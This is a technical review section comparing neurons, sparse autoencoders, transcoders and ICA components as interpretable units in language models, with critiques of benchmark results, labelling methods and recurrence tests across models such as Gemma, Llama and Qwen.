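Testing neurons on one behaviour can't show whether they are good units in general. In *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) evaluated neurons on the tests in *SAEBench*. The "key-value memories" in the title are MLP blocks, viewed as memories in which each neuron has a key that switches it on and a value that it adds to the output. The table shows results for a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B. The labelling score measures how well a language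 model can predict from a unit's label whether the unit is active.

| Units | Labelling score | Sparse probing | Absorption (lower is better) | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 0.782 | 0.846 | 0.087 | 0.699 |
| Transcoder | 0.790 | 0.854 | 0.025 | 0.637 |
| All neurons | 0.710 | 0.827 | 0.000 | 1.000 |
| Ten strongest neurons per token | 0.772 | 0.768 | 0.000 | 0.160 |
| Neurons with random weights | 0.679 | 0.798 | 0.007 | 1.000 |

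Keeping only the ten strongest neurons on each token raises the labelling score from 0.710 to 0.772, close to the SAE's score. In Llama-3.1-8B, it rises from 0.751 to 0.807, compared with 0.817 for the SAE. Much of the difference in labelling scores between neurons and SAE units seems to come from weak neuron activity. But the ten neurons account for only 16% of the variance in the block's output, so good labels for them leave most of that output undescribed.

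Ye and colleagues conclude that SAEs have only a small advantage, and they count the low absorption score in favour of neurons. The last row of the table, for neurons with random weights, weakens both claims. These neurons have an absorption score of 0.007, so a score near zero doesn't show that units are good. They also score 0.798 on sparse probing, just below the trained neurons and above the ten strongest. If a test barely separates trained neurons from random ones, near-equal scores for neurons and SAEs are weak evidence that the SAEs' advantage is small.

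The SAE did clearly better on spurious correlation removal (0.170, compared with 0.041 for neurons), but this is one of the tests that Chanin advised researchers to abandon. In another test, the goal was to change one fact about an entity, such as a country's capital, without changing the others. Editing either kind of unit almost never produced the intended change.

One of the researchers also rated 200 units by reading the ten texts that most activated each one, without knowing which kind of unit it was. The rater could interpret 14 of 50 neurons, 18 of 50 neurons after the top-ten rule, 15 of 50 SAE units and 27 of 50 transcoder units. The transcoder's lead is probably real, but most of it comes from units that respond to a particular word or punctuation mark. Units that responded to a broader concept were about equally common in every group, with between 8 and 11 in each. These ratings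 differ greatly from those by Bricken and colleagues, in which SAE units did far better than neurons.

The rater in the newer study also guessed where each unit came from. The guesses were right for 86% of the ordinary neurons but only 28% of the neurons after the top-ten rule, close to the 25% expected by chance. The rater had recognised ordinary neurons by their small, variable values, not by what they responded to. Raters in a blind comparison of neurons with SAE units may therefore be able to tell which units are neurons unless the researchers threshold the neurons first.

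### Labels that predict what a neuron does

Tigges and colleagues studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, to follow up Cammarata's claim that most neurons have one main job. In such a model, each MLP block consists of many smaller networks called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them.

The researchers traced which earlier neurons drive a given neuron and which later ones use its output, instead of sorting the texts that activate it by topic. They grouped the occasions on which these connections were similar, called each group a mode, and counted each mode as one job. Most neurons had either a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect. Two texts on unrelated topics can belong to the same mode, so this result doesn't contradict the older finding that neurons respond to unrelated texts. The researchers accept that some neurons are genuinely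 polysemantic.

AI agents ran experiments on the neurons and wrote the labels, which did well in three tests:

- A language model that saw only the label could tell whether a neuron would be active in a passage with 95% accuracy, when the alternative was random text.
- Replacing a neuron's strong activations with values simulated from its label recovered 73% of the recoverable damage from removing the neuron.
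- The labels were good enough for an agent to write text that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

The second result is the most informative, because it concerns the model's predictions and not just when the neuron is active. The 95% figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because random text seldom resembles what activates a given neuron, so even a label that is much too broad could do well. Near misses, such as "stop" without a "don't" before it, would be a harder test. All the results concern strong activations. This focus is sensible, because most of a neuron's effect came from the top 3% and bottom 3% of its range, but the labels may not describe the rest of the range.

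It is also unclear how much of this depends on the architecture. Tigges and colleagues left the expert that processes every token unchanged. inneratom-ai calculate that with that expert included, the rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%. In two other mixture-of-experts models, they found that neurons looked selective largely because each expert receives only similar tokens. When they sorted the tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, the neurons looked almost as selective. They have not yet run this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues used, where the router's choice depends much less on the token's identity.

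Neurons can be useful even without a complete account of what they do. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, selected neurons by what activates them and what they add to the output, without further training. The neurons were generally better than keyword search at detecting harmful text, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering a model's behaviour with the neurons' output vectors worked about as well as steering it with trained methods.

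### Neurons inside transcoders

If neurons are reasonable units, a transcoder, which is a dictionary trained to imitate an MLP block, might rediscover them. Ye and colleagues found little sign of this in Gemma-2-2B when they compared each neuron's output vector with the transcoder's decoder vectors. Only 5.7% of neurons had a match with a cosine similarity above 0.9, and 41% had none above 0.3. The matched neurons were easier to interpret, though. A rater could make sense of 23 of 50, compared with 9 of 50 unmatched neurons.

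Shabalin and Piotrowski used a lower threshold but also required a match on the input side. They call a transcoder unit a neuron feature if its encoder and decoder have cosine similarities above 0.6 or 0.7 with the input and output directions, respectively, of the same neuron, with each neuron split by sign. Random directions in 2,560 dimensions rarely have a similarity above 0.1, so such a match is very unlikely to be an accident. In most of the transcoders they examined, these units formed a cluster clearly separate from the rest.

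They examined 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. The table shows some of the results at a layer two thirds of the way through each model, with a threshold of 0.6. Activity here means the number of times units are active, regardless of how strongly.

| Model | Transcoder units | Neuron features as a share of units | Neuron features as a share of activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 262,000 | 5.9% | 57.9% |
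| Gemma 3 4B | 262,000 | 8.9% | 63.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 262,000 | 37.1% | 82.8% |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 164,000 | 4.5% | 47.1% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 164,000 | 11.8% | 57.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32,000 | 39.4% | 64.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 131,000 | 16.2% | 59.2% |

Neuron features are a minority of the units but are active much more often than the others. Many are copies of one another. The Gemma 3 27B transcoder has about 97,000 neuron features, but the layer has only 43,008 neurons even when we count each neuron twice, once for each sign.

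A neuron feature differs slightly from the neuron it matches. In a late layer of Gemma 3 4B, the typical neuron feature was active about a third as often as its neuron, so the transcoder does some of the thresholding that Shabalin and Piotrowski recommend for neurons.

The high shares also depend on how the transcoder was trained. When the two researchers trained their own TopK transcoders on the same layer of Gemma 3 4B, neuron features accounted for 13% to 25% of the activity, compared with 64% in the table. A stricter threshold may explain some of this difference, but initialization also matters. When they initialized the encoders with the neurons' input directions instead of random ones, the share of encoders that resembled a neuron (a similarity above 0.5) rose from 11% to 92%, and the transcoder reached the same loss sooner. Very different dictionaries can therefore approximate the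 same layer about equally well.

### Which transcoder units belong to the model

Paulo and Belrose had found that many of an SAE's units have no close match in an SAE trained from a different random seed. Shabalin and Piotrowski repeated the test with pairs of transcoders on Gemma 3 4B. Of the 32,000 units in the smallest transcoder, 9,800 had a close match in the other transcoder of the pair, and 78% of these were neuron features. Of the million units in the largest, 22,000 had a match, and 48% of these were neuron features. At both sizes, more than 90% of the neuron features had a match.

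The researchers conclude that most of the units that transcoders learn reliably are neuron features. This holds for most of the sizes they tried but not for the largest, where over 11,000 recurring units were not neuron features. Those units deserve more study because they are the best candidates for real features that no single neuron represents.

Recurrence also has limited significance here, because the neurons are fixed parts of the block that both transcoders learn to imitate, and both can be expected to copy them. Matching the block's own neurons makes these features more trustworthy as descriptions of its computation, but it doesn't make them monosemantic.

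The second test compares how the transcoder and the MLP block respond to small changes in their input. It uses the Jacobian, a table of the rates at which each output number changes with each input number for one token. The transcoder's Jacobian is a sum of terms, one for each active unit, made from that unit's encoder and decoder vectors. In a late layer of Gemma 3 4B, the cosine similarity between the transcoder's Jacobian and the block's was about 0.3. The neuron features alone also reached about 0.3, while all the other units together reached about 0.05.

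This suggests that the other units reproduce the block's outputs without reproducing its computation. But the test favours neurons, since the block's Jacobian is a sum of terms from its neurons. The Jacobian also describes how the block responds to input changes that never occur in real text, and transcoders aren't trained to reproduce those responses. A unit could accurately track what several neurons do together on ordinary text and still do badly on this test.

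Some units seem to be left over from the start of training. In the TopK transcoders, units that were not neuron features still had a median similarity of 0.48 to their random starting directions, while neuron features had moved almost completely away from theirs. In a JumpReLU transcoder, however, most active units had moved far from their starting directions, whether or not they matched a neuron.

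### Reconstruction and replacement

Shabalin and Piotrowski used the fraction of variance unexplained to measure how closely a substitute for an MLP block reproduces the block's output. To measure how well the whole model works with the substitute in place, they used the KL divergence between the model's next-token probabilities with and without the substitute. It is zero if the probabilities stay the same and grows as they differ more.

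Keeping only the strongest neurons did badly on both measures. In Gemma 3 4B, the unexplained fraction was above 1, which is worse than always returning the average output. The researchers then trained one matrix per layer to correct the output of the kept neurons. With this correction, the neurons had a lower KL divergence than the transcoders but a much larger reconstruction error. The same pattern appeared in other models. Some of what a transcoder reconstructs therefore seems to matter little for the model's predictions.

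The comparison is not entirely even, because the researchers trained the correction partly to reduce the KL divergence, whereas transcoders normally learn only to reconstruct the output. The correction also has about 6.5 million weights per layer in Gemma 3 4B, so these are no longer unmodified neurons. The public Gemma transcoders did better than neurons on another measure, the share of a traced computation that runs through the chosen units instead of error terms, when 10 to 100 units were active.

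Other researchers had traced addition in Llama-3.1-8B to 28 neurons in one layer. Shabalin and Piotrowski found neuron features for these neurons in three public transcoders, and removing their contributions lowered the model's accuracy on addition from 94.3% to 30.6%. Someone who found these features with a transcoder would in effect have found the neurons.

In another case, transcoder units were easier to interpret than neurons, as the original argument for dictionaries predicts. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", it activates three polysemantic neurons in one layer and no neuron specifically for red. Transcoder units that combined two to four neurons had a clearer meaning, and some responded only to red.

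### How much neurons leave unexplained

Researchers found the addition neurons using tasks they had chosen in advance. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026), Shilov, Fel and colleagues instead searched Llama-3.1-8B for groups of neurons, using ten million ordinary prompts. For each prompt, they found the five neurons in each layer with the largest estimated effect on the next token. They then linked neurons that appeared together more often than expected by chance and divided the resulting network into communities of at most 128 neurons.

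A community counts as explaining a prompt in some set of layers only if it passes three tests on new text:

1. Removing the community's neurons from those layers changes the prediction substantially.
2. Removing all the other MLP neurons in those layers, apart from a few that are nearly always important, leaves the prediction almost unchanged.
3. Removing the community as well changes the prediction substantially, so the layers matter in the first place.

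One community of six neurons, each in a different layer, makes the model choose a word that starts with a vowel after "an". On 8,000 prompts ending in "an", removing the six gave a median KL divergence of 4.99, while removing six random neurons usually did almost nothing. Removing the other 86,006 neurons in those layers, while keeping the six and four more that are nearly always important, gave a divergence of only 0.053.

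Removing any one of the six neurons has little effect, because the others make up for it. This is true even of the strongest, which can do most of the job alone. A researcher who removed neurons one at a time would therefore conclude that none of them was important. The redundancy varies between communities, and in one that copies names from earlier in the text, removing a single neuron ruins the prediction.

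Such clear cases are uncommon. The communities explained at least one layer's contribution on 10.3% of new prompts, at least four layers' on 8.7%, and at least twelve layers' on 3.3%. As a baseline, the researchers ran a smaller experiment in which they shuffled neurons between communities within each layer. The shuffled groups explained about 3% of prompts, compared with 9.9% for the real communities.

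This is not an upper limit, because the method considers only the last token of each prompt, puts each neuron in just one community at a time, and can miss behaviours that are rare in its data. But most of the prompts it does explain are simple. A language model classified 86% of them as involving common phrases, formatting, grammar or the suppression of particular words, and only 3% as involving recalling facts or computing something. We would therefore expect neurons to do well on the subject-verb task that Arora and colleagues used.

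Neuron features' share of transcoder activity also depends on depth. In Gemma 3 4B and Qwen 3 4B, it is close to zero in the first layers and rises above half only around the middle of the model. Shabalin and Piotrowski suggest that early neurons may be more polysemantic, which would make copying them less useful to a transcoder. Results for late layers may therefore not hold for early ones.

### Factual recall

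The strongest evidence for SAE units over neurons in models of this size comes from tests of factual recall. In *The Knowledge Microscope*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025) gave Gemma-2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters a standard set of factual prompts. Removing the residual-stream SAE units most involved in each answer lowered the probability of the correct answer by about 85% of its original value, nearly twice as much as removing the most involved neurons. A single SAE unit had about three times the effect of a single neuron. The SAE units' labels had an average interpretability score of about 0.6, four times the score of the neurons' labels.

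They also ran ICA on activations from the MLP blocks. In the 9-billion-parameter model, SAE units from those blocks scored about 0.64 for their labels, twice as high as the ICA components, and removing them had about 1.3 times the effect of removing ICA components. Overall, SAE units scored highest, followed by ICA components and then neurons, the order that the 2023 results suggested. But the study predates the repairs by Liu and Han, so the ICA fit may have been poor.

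The removal tests are also biased towards SAE units. An SAE unit in the residual stream can contain contributions from many earlier layers, while a neuron contains one contribution from one layer, so removing the neuron would probably do less damage. Chen and colleagues also removed SAE units by replacing the whole activation with a reconstruction that left those units out, so the measured drop may include damage from the SAE's reconstruction error. Cunningham and colleagues avoided this by adding only the resulting change in the reconstruction to the original activation.

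Neither problem affects the labels, where the gap is large. But a low score for single neurons may partly reflect how a model stores a fact. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, which generally represent concepts related to the fact. Each neuron might then have a sensible meaning, such as a country or a profession, without a label that matches the fact.

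### No neurons for the residual stream

All the favourable results concern activity inside MLP blocks. They provide no neurons to use as units in the residual stream, where Liu and Han fitted ICA and Cunningham and colleagues obtained their main SAE results. The stream's own coordinates are no substitute, because they are no easier to interpret than random directions.

We can describe part of the stream with neurons, because each MLP block adds the sum of its neurons' output vectors. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, which makes this description more practical. But the stream also contains the token's embedding and everything the attention blocks have added, which don't come from neurons. In their work on circuits, Arora and colleagues leave attention running while they switch neurons off, so a list of neurons doesn't show how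 information moved from one token to another.

Even the part of the stream that comes from neurons is hard to interpret one neuron at a time. Before layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the earlier blocks have added contributions from 225,280 neurons to a vector of 2,560 numbers, and many of these contributions overlap or cancel. No single neuron has to show how strongly the stream represents "this text is French" at that point, but an ICA component or an SAE unit might, because both methods look for directions in the sum.

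## How the choice of units changes the labels

The residual stream of Gemma 3 4B has 2,560 dimensions, so ICA can find at most 2,560 components at each layer. Even if both ends of every component were meaningful, a layer would need only 5,120 labels. An MLP block in the same model has 10,240 neurons, and a public transcoder for the block has about 262,000 units. With fewer units, each label must cover more of the text, and specific things must be described as combinations of broader ones.

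Liu and Han ran ICA on the embeddings of Qwen 3.5 2B Base, which has one vector for each of 248,320 tokens. There are far too few components for every word to have its own, so words share them. "Queen" scores high on components labelled "Royal" and "Woman, Female" and on one for the letter Q. "King" also scores high on "Royal" and has a component for the letter K. Sharing works well for "queen" because its meaning divides into parts that other words have too, but less well for "social security", which means something that neither word suggests alone.

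### Two-word phrases

Shabalin and Piotrowski trained probes on single units, using the 113 datasets that Kantamneni and colleagues collected. In Gemma 3 4B, a single neuron did better than a single transcoder unit on 70 datasets and worse on 18. Across models, the datasets on which transcoders had a clear advantage over neurons were consistently those that tested whether a particular two-word phrase was present.

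The researchers therefore built a larger test from 1,500 phrases, such as "public health" and "prime factors", whose words occur together much more often than by chance. Each phrase had 3,200 text samples. Half contained the phrase, a quarter had only its first word and a quarter had only its second. For each phrase, the researchers found the unit in the first six layers that best separated samples containing the phrase from the rest. They then checked whether the web text that activated this unit most strongly contained the phrase.

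| Model | Units | Number per layer | Top text contains the phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | Neurons | 10,240 | 0.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | Public transcoder | 262,000 | 75.6% |
| Qwen 3 4B | Neurons | 9,728 | 0.6% |
| Qwen 3 4B | TopK transcoder | 262,000 | 2.6% |
| Qwen 3 4B | Matryoshka TopK transcoder | 262,000 | 21.7% |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | Neurons in routed experts | 90,112 | 20.1% |

The neurons did carry information about the phrases. A probe on the best neuron in a layer of Gemma 3 4B ranked a sample with the phrase above one without it 85% to 89% of the time. A probe on eight neurons did so more than 98% of the time. But labelling procedures start from the texts that activate a unit most, and for these neurons those texts were about something else. A researcher reading the neuron labels would therefore not learn that the layer represents the phrase.

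The number of units doesn't fully explain the differences. The two Qwen transcoders are the same size and detect the phrases about equally well, but the Matryoshka version is eight times as likely to have the phrase in its top text. Gemma 4, a mixture-of-experts model, reaches a similar rate without a learned dictionary. Shabalin and Piotrowski take this as preliminary evidence that large mixture-of-experts models have more specific neurons.

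A match in the top text also doesn't guarantee a specific label, because a unit that is most active on "public health" might respond to "public safety" too. The test did not include ICA, but ICA could not provide a separate end of a component for most of the phrases. The researchers found 11,614 phrases that were common enough to use, more than twice the number of labels that ICA could provide for one layer of Gemma 3 4B's residual stream.

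### Two ends, two labels

Liu and Han label the two ends of an ICA component separately, because each end may respond to something different. Their component for the word "after" in GPT-2 Small has large negative scores. In a sentence about going out to play after homework, "after" scores −22.4, while "when" in its place scores −1.0. An explainer given only the highest-scoring words would not receive "after".

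In a gated neuron, the sign of the activity also changes the effect on the output. Shabalin and Piotrowski describe a neuron in Gemma 3 27B that promotes "sorry" and "apologies" when its activity is negative. They list four texts on which it is strongly negative, and only one contains an apology. So a researcher who looked only at the texts that make this neuron negative could still miss what it does.

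### Strong and weak activity

Neurons are easiest to label at their highest activations. Shabalin and Piotrowski measured this in Gemma 3 4B with a sorting test, which works as follows:

1. Show a judge, here the language model Claude Haiku 4.5, ten texts that activate one unit and ten that activate another.
2. Show it one more text that activates one of the two units.
3. Ask which unit the new text belongs to.

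When the ten texts were those with the highest activations, the judge did about as well with neurons as with transcoder units. The researchers also divided each unit's active texts into ten equal groups, from weakest to strongest activation, and took one text from each. On these texts, the judge did noticeably worse with neurons than with transcoder units.

A label based on a neuron's top texts may fail at lower activations, as with the apostrophe coordinate in Pythia-70M. The test is also easier than writing a good label, because the judge needs only a vague idea of each unit if the two respond to very different things.

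The 4,096 strongest activations of one polysemantic neuron involved in translating the Russian word for "red" include activations on "red", "transparent", "clarity", "display", "visible", "appear" and "redirect". Of these words, two units in one of the researchers' own transcoders respond only to "red". A third unit responds to transparency in communication, and a fourth to appearance and visibility. But the public transcoder they examined had a copy of the neuron, which also responded to both "red" and "transparent". Two transcoders can therefore lead to different labels for the same word.

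Most of the words on the neuron's list are also related. Several have to do with being seen, and "redirect" begins with "red". Cammarata's recursive generalization would predict a chain like this, but we would need the neuron's training history to confirm it.

### One word in four places

Liu and Han examined the word "bank" in a short paragraph to see how ICA describes a word with two meanings. A woman goes to a bank to deposit a check and later sits on the grassy bank of a river. She then reflects that she has come across the word all day, "first a bank" with counters and vaults, "then a bank" of earth. The table gives some of the five strongest components at each occurrence in GPT-2 Small.

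| Occurrence of "bank" | Layer 8 | Layer 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Where Maya deposits the check | Financial; place or building; early in the document | Department; investment; dollar sign |
| The grassy bank | Water; follows "on"; financial | Crouch or sit; body movement; on something |
| "First a bank" | Financial; follows "a"; place or building | Department; investment; area or field |
| "Then a bank" | Place or building; follows "a"; financial | Area or field; department; investment |

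In the embeddings, all four occurrences of "bank" have identical components, including "Bank, Mortgage" and one for the letter B. They differ only after later layers add context. No single component separates the financial meaning from the river meaning. The grassy bank has ICA components for a scene of water, sitting and movement, and each occurrence also has components for grammar or position.

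The label "financial" fits the last row, even though the bank there is made of earth. When the model processes "bank", the preceding words are about counters and vaults, and it has not yet reached "of earth". A judge who has read the whole sentence could wrongly count the label as false. *NeuronScope*, a method for labelling neurons, avoids a similar error by telling the explainer that a neuron's activity can depend only on earlier words.

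Following one component through a sentence can also correct a label that is too narrow. Component 67 in layer 6 stays active from "bank" to "cash", so "financial" fits it better than "the word bank". Component 273 in the same layer peaks near "to study" in a sentence about arriving at a library. It also responds when Maya stops at the bank and waits in line, so it seems to track going somewhere for a purpose.

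Most SAE units in the example sentence peaked on one token, and a researcher can often label such a unit by naming that token. An ICA component that stays active across a phrase needs a label for what the words have in common, and its highest-scoring token may be misleading. For example, a component for video-game language scores 16.4 on "by" in a sentence about healers overwhelmed by damage, but −0.3 in a matching sentence about a team overwhelmed by its workload. The word "by" has no special connection with games, so the label has to come from the context.

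### How much context a component needs

To measure how far a component depends on context, Liu and Han introduced the effective receptive field (ERF). This is the average number of tokens that the model must read for the component to become active again. They calculated it in four steps:

1. Find the component's strongest score, positive or negative, and collect all examples with the same sign and at least half that strength. There are usually about 20.
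2. For each example, run the model on the target token alone, then on the last two tokens, and so on up to 11.
3. Stop when the component is among the 15 strongest on the target token and has the correct sign. Record the number of tokens used, or 11 if this never happens.
4. Average these numbers over the examples.

As a formula,

$$\text{ERF}(j)=\frac{1}{|E_j|}\sum_{e\in E_j} k_j(e),$$

where $E_j$ is the set of examples for component $j$ and $k_j(e)$ is the number of tokens recorded for example $e$.

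| Component | Model | ERF | Excess kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word "after" | GPT-2 Small | 1.0 | 298 |
| "Water, Removed" | GPT-2 Small | 1.0 | 6.7 |
| Gaming language | GPT-2 Small | 3.2 | 31 |
| Female-centred narrative | Gemma 2 2B | 6.6 | 10 |
| Repetition of an earlier section header | GPT-2 Small | 7.7 | 23 |
| Reference back to one of two alternatives | Gemma 2 2B | 8.6 | 9.8 |
| Memorised string in code | Qwen 3.5 2B Base | 11 or more | 184 |

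Components that need only one token dominate the early layers. Components that need more context become more common with depth, although those that need the most context are often most common in the middle layers. ERF values from different models are not strictly comparable, because it is harder for a component to rank among the 15 strongest when there are more components.

In all three models, components with higher kurtosis tended to need less context. The rank correlations were between −0.41 and −0.50, so there are many exceptions, including "Water, Removed" and the memorised string.

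This supports Liu and Han's explanation for the weak correlation that Cunningham and colleagues found between kurtosis and interpretability scores. Liu and Han suggest that it arises because units that need little context are easier to label. If a unit depends on something several tokens earlier, the explainer's 64-token fragment may include the relevant words, but the explainer still has to identify them. Cunningham and colleagues note that the language models of the time sometimes struggled with patterns centred on the previous or next token.

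The two correlations don't prove this explanation, because one comes from SAE units and the other from ICA components. Kurtosis has a correlation of 0.24 with score and −0.5 with ERF. Even if both values came from the same units and were ordinary correlations, the correlation between ERF and score could be anywhere from −0.96 to 0.72. A direct test would be to run the automated scoring on ICA components and compare the scores with the components' ERFs.

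### Checking ICA labels by hand

In Liu and Han's hand-labelling study, expert annotators examined 50 randomly chosen components from each of the three models, including some from the embeddings. For each component, they labelled only the end with the strongest score. They read the top examples and proposed a label, then tested it by writing sentences that should activate the component and similar ones that should not. They revised the label until it fitted the results.

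| Confidence in the label | GPT-2 Small | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 3.5 2B Base | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 44 | 43 | 40 | 127 |
| Medium | 4 | 3 | 1 | 8 |
| Low | 1 | 2 | 4 | 7 |
| Unclear | 1 | 2 | 5 | 8 |

Of the 150 components, 142 received a label that the annotators did not consider unclear. Most labels were fairly local, with 54 mainly about a word and 33 about a phrase.

A second expert then tested the 127 high-confidence labels with new pairs of sentences and scored each one out of 10. This expert judged 121 labels to be supported and six to be partly supported, and rejected none. The expert gave 112 labels a score of at least 8.

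The second expert's revisions suggest that "supported" was a lenient standard. The first annotators had labelled one component "Scientific research, Citation". The much narrower revised label describes the full stop after the title in a scientific reference. The component scored −16.0 in a formatted reference to a well-known paper, but only 0.1 in an ordinary sentence about the same paper and its lead author. The original label received 9 points even though it covers both.

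The component list also gives some support to the link between context and ease of labelling. Of the eight components with unclear labels, seven had an ERF of at least 4.6, compared with 18 of the 127 with high-confidence labels. Low kurtosis distinguished the two groups even more clearly, with six of the eight having an excess kurtosis below 1.5, compared with one of the 127. But the annotators could see both numbers while labelling and used the ERF to decide how much context to read, so their confidence was not independent of these measures.

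This study is good evidence that people can find sensible labels for most converged ICA components if they run experiments. It had no matching sample of SAE units or neurons, so it can't show whether ICA components are easier to label than other units. The rater in Ye and colleagues' study could interpret a much smaller share of SAE units, but ran no experiments. The second expert in Liu and Han's study knew the proposed label before testing it, which makes agreement more likely.

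### Two disputed SAE labels

A component from one method can also help check the label of a unit from another. Liu and Han took some of their labelled components and looked up the nearest SAE units on Neuronpedia, a website that hosts labels for SAE units. They argue that two of the labels there are incomplete or too narrow.

One SAE unit from Gemma 2 2B had the label "positive affirmations and encouragement". The nearest ICA component had the label "female-centred narrative", so Liu and Han tested whether the SAE unit also responds to gender. Its activity was 99.5 on a sentence about a woman passionate about books, travel and beauty. It fell to 77.0 when they changed the woman to a man, and to 40.75 for a man passionate about cars, football and video games.

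Gender clearly affects this unit, so the public label is incomplete. But changing the hobbies had a larger effect than changing the gender. All three sentences are cheerful, so testing whether encouragement also matters would require a sentence about a woman in a bad mood.

The other correction has weaker support. The public label for a GPT-2 unit refers to numbers and symbols in mathematics or programming. Liu and Han found that the unit was also active on repeated or template-like text outside code, which matches their label for the nearest ICA component, "conditional repetition". This suggests that the public label is too narrow, but the annotators had low confidence in their own label, so it is not a reliable replacement.

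### Several labels for one unit

If a neuron responds to several things, a researcher can keep it as the unit and give it several labels. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that gives each unit five labels. The method collects 1,000 texts from the top 1% of the unit's activity and sorts them into five groups by meaning. A language model writes one label for each group.

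Another step tests a label by generating ten texts that fit it and comparing the unit's activity on them with its activity on 1,000 random texts. Each matching text is paired with each random text, and the score is the share of pairs in which the unit is more active on the matching text, so chance would give 0.5. The earlier methods in the table give each unit a single label.

| Units | Earlier method | Average of five PRISM labels | Best of five |
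|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL neurons | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct neurons | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.71 |
| GPT-2 Small SAE units | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Gemma Scope SAE units | 0.58 | 0.43 | 0.54 |

For neurons, the best of five labels is clearly better than a single label, but this isn't the case for SAE units. We would expect this if neurons have several meanings and SAE units have one. The five labels for a Gemma Scope unit were also the most alike, which again suggests a single meaning. In a small study with seven people and eight units, human ratings of how closely the labels were related mostly agreed with the automatic measure.

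Picking the best of five labels gives PRISM an advantage even if the labels are useless. With ten matching texts and 1,000 random ones, the score of a useless label has a standard deviation of about 0.09, so the best of five would average about 0.61. The neurons' scores of 0.71 and 0.85 are still higher, but the improvement is smaller than it looks. The average PRISM label is no better than the single label from an earlier method.

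The low scores for SAE units may come partly from how the test treats ties. Under the paper's formula, a pair counts as a success only if the unit is strictly more active on the matching text, so a sparse unit that is exactly zero on both texts counts as a failure. This could explain the average of 0.43 for Gemma Scope. The table is therefore weak evidence for Kopf and colleagues' conclusion that neurons are easier to interpret reliably than SAE units.

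PRISM always makes five groups, and it groups texts by their overall meaning instead of by what triggered the unit. A neuron that responds to the word "bank" could therefore get one label about loans and another about rivers. PRISM also uses only positive activity, so it misses what gated neurons in Llama do when their activity is negative.

*NeuronScope* lets the number of labels vary. A language model first writes broad descriptions of a neuron from the texts that activate it most, then splits the descriptions into statements with one condition each. The method groups similar statements, keeps one from each group, and rewrites it up to five times, guided by the correlation between predicted and actual activity. This rewriting raised the average correlation by about 0.05 to 0.10. In one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, it rose from 0.334 to 0.390.

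Neurons in Llama-3.1-8B received about five labels each, while those in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B received between two and three. These numbers come from the 200 most frequently active neurons in each layer, which may not be typical, and a neuron's number of labels can differ from its number of meanings. One Llama neuron has an existing label about particular American cities, such as Corvallis, Pullman and Stillwater, all university towns. *NeuronScope* replaces it with three labels: the token "Rolla" (another such town), towns known for an institution or event, and towns anywhere in the world. Each of these is broader than the one before, and the original label was arguably more useful.

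Splitting a description can also lose part of it. For another neuron, two of the 16 intermediate statements are about calculation, but none of the six final labels mentions calculation. Three of the six labels overlap because they concern code comments or the "#" symbol that often introduces them.

When a neuron has several labels, a researcher also has to work out which one applies to a given token. Shabalin and Piotrowski's work suggests that the researcher could often do this by checking which other neurons are active on the same token. For 50 random neurons in Gemma 3 4B, they sorted each neuron's strongest activations into 16 groups according to which other neurons were also active. A language model given texts from two groups could tell them apart 93% of the time. In a harder version, it was given only texts that activated the four other neurons most closely associated with each group,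 and it chose the right group 76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.
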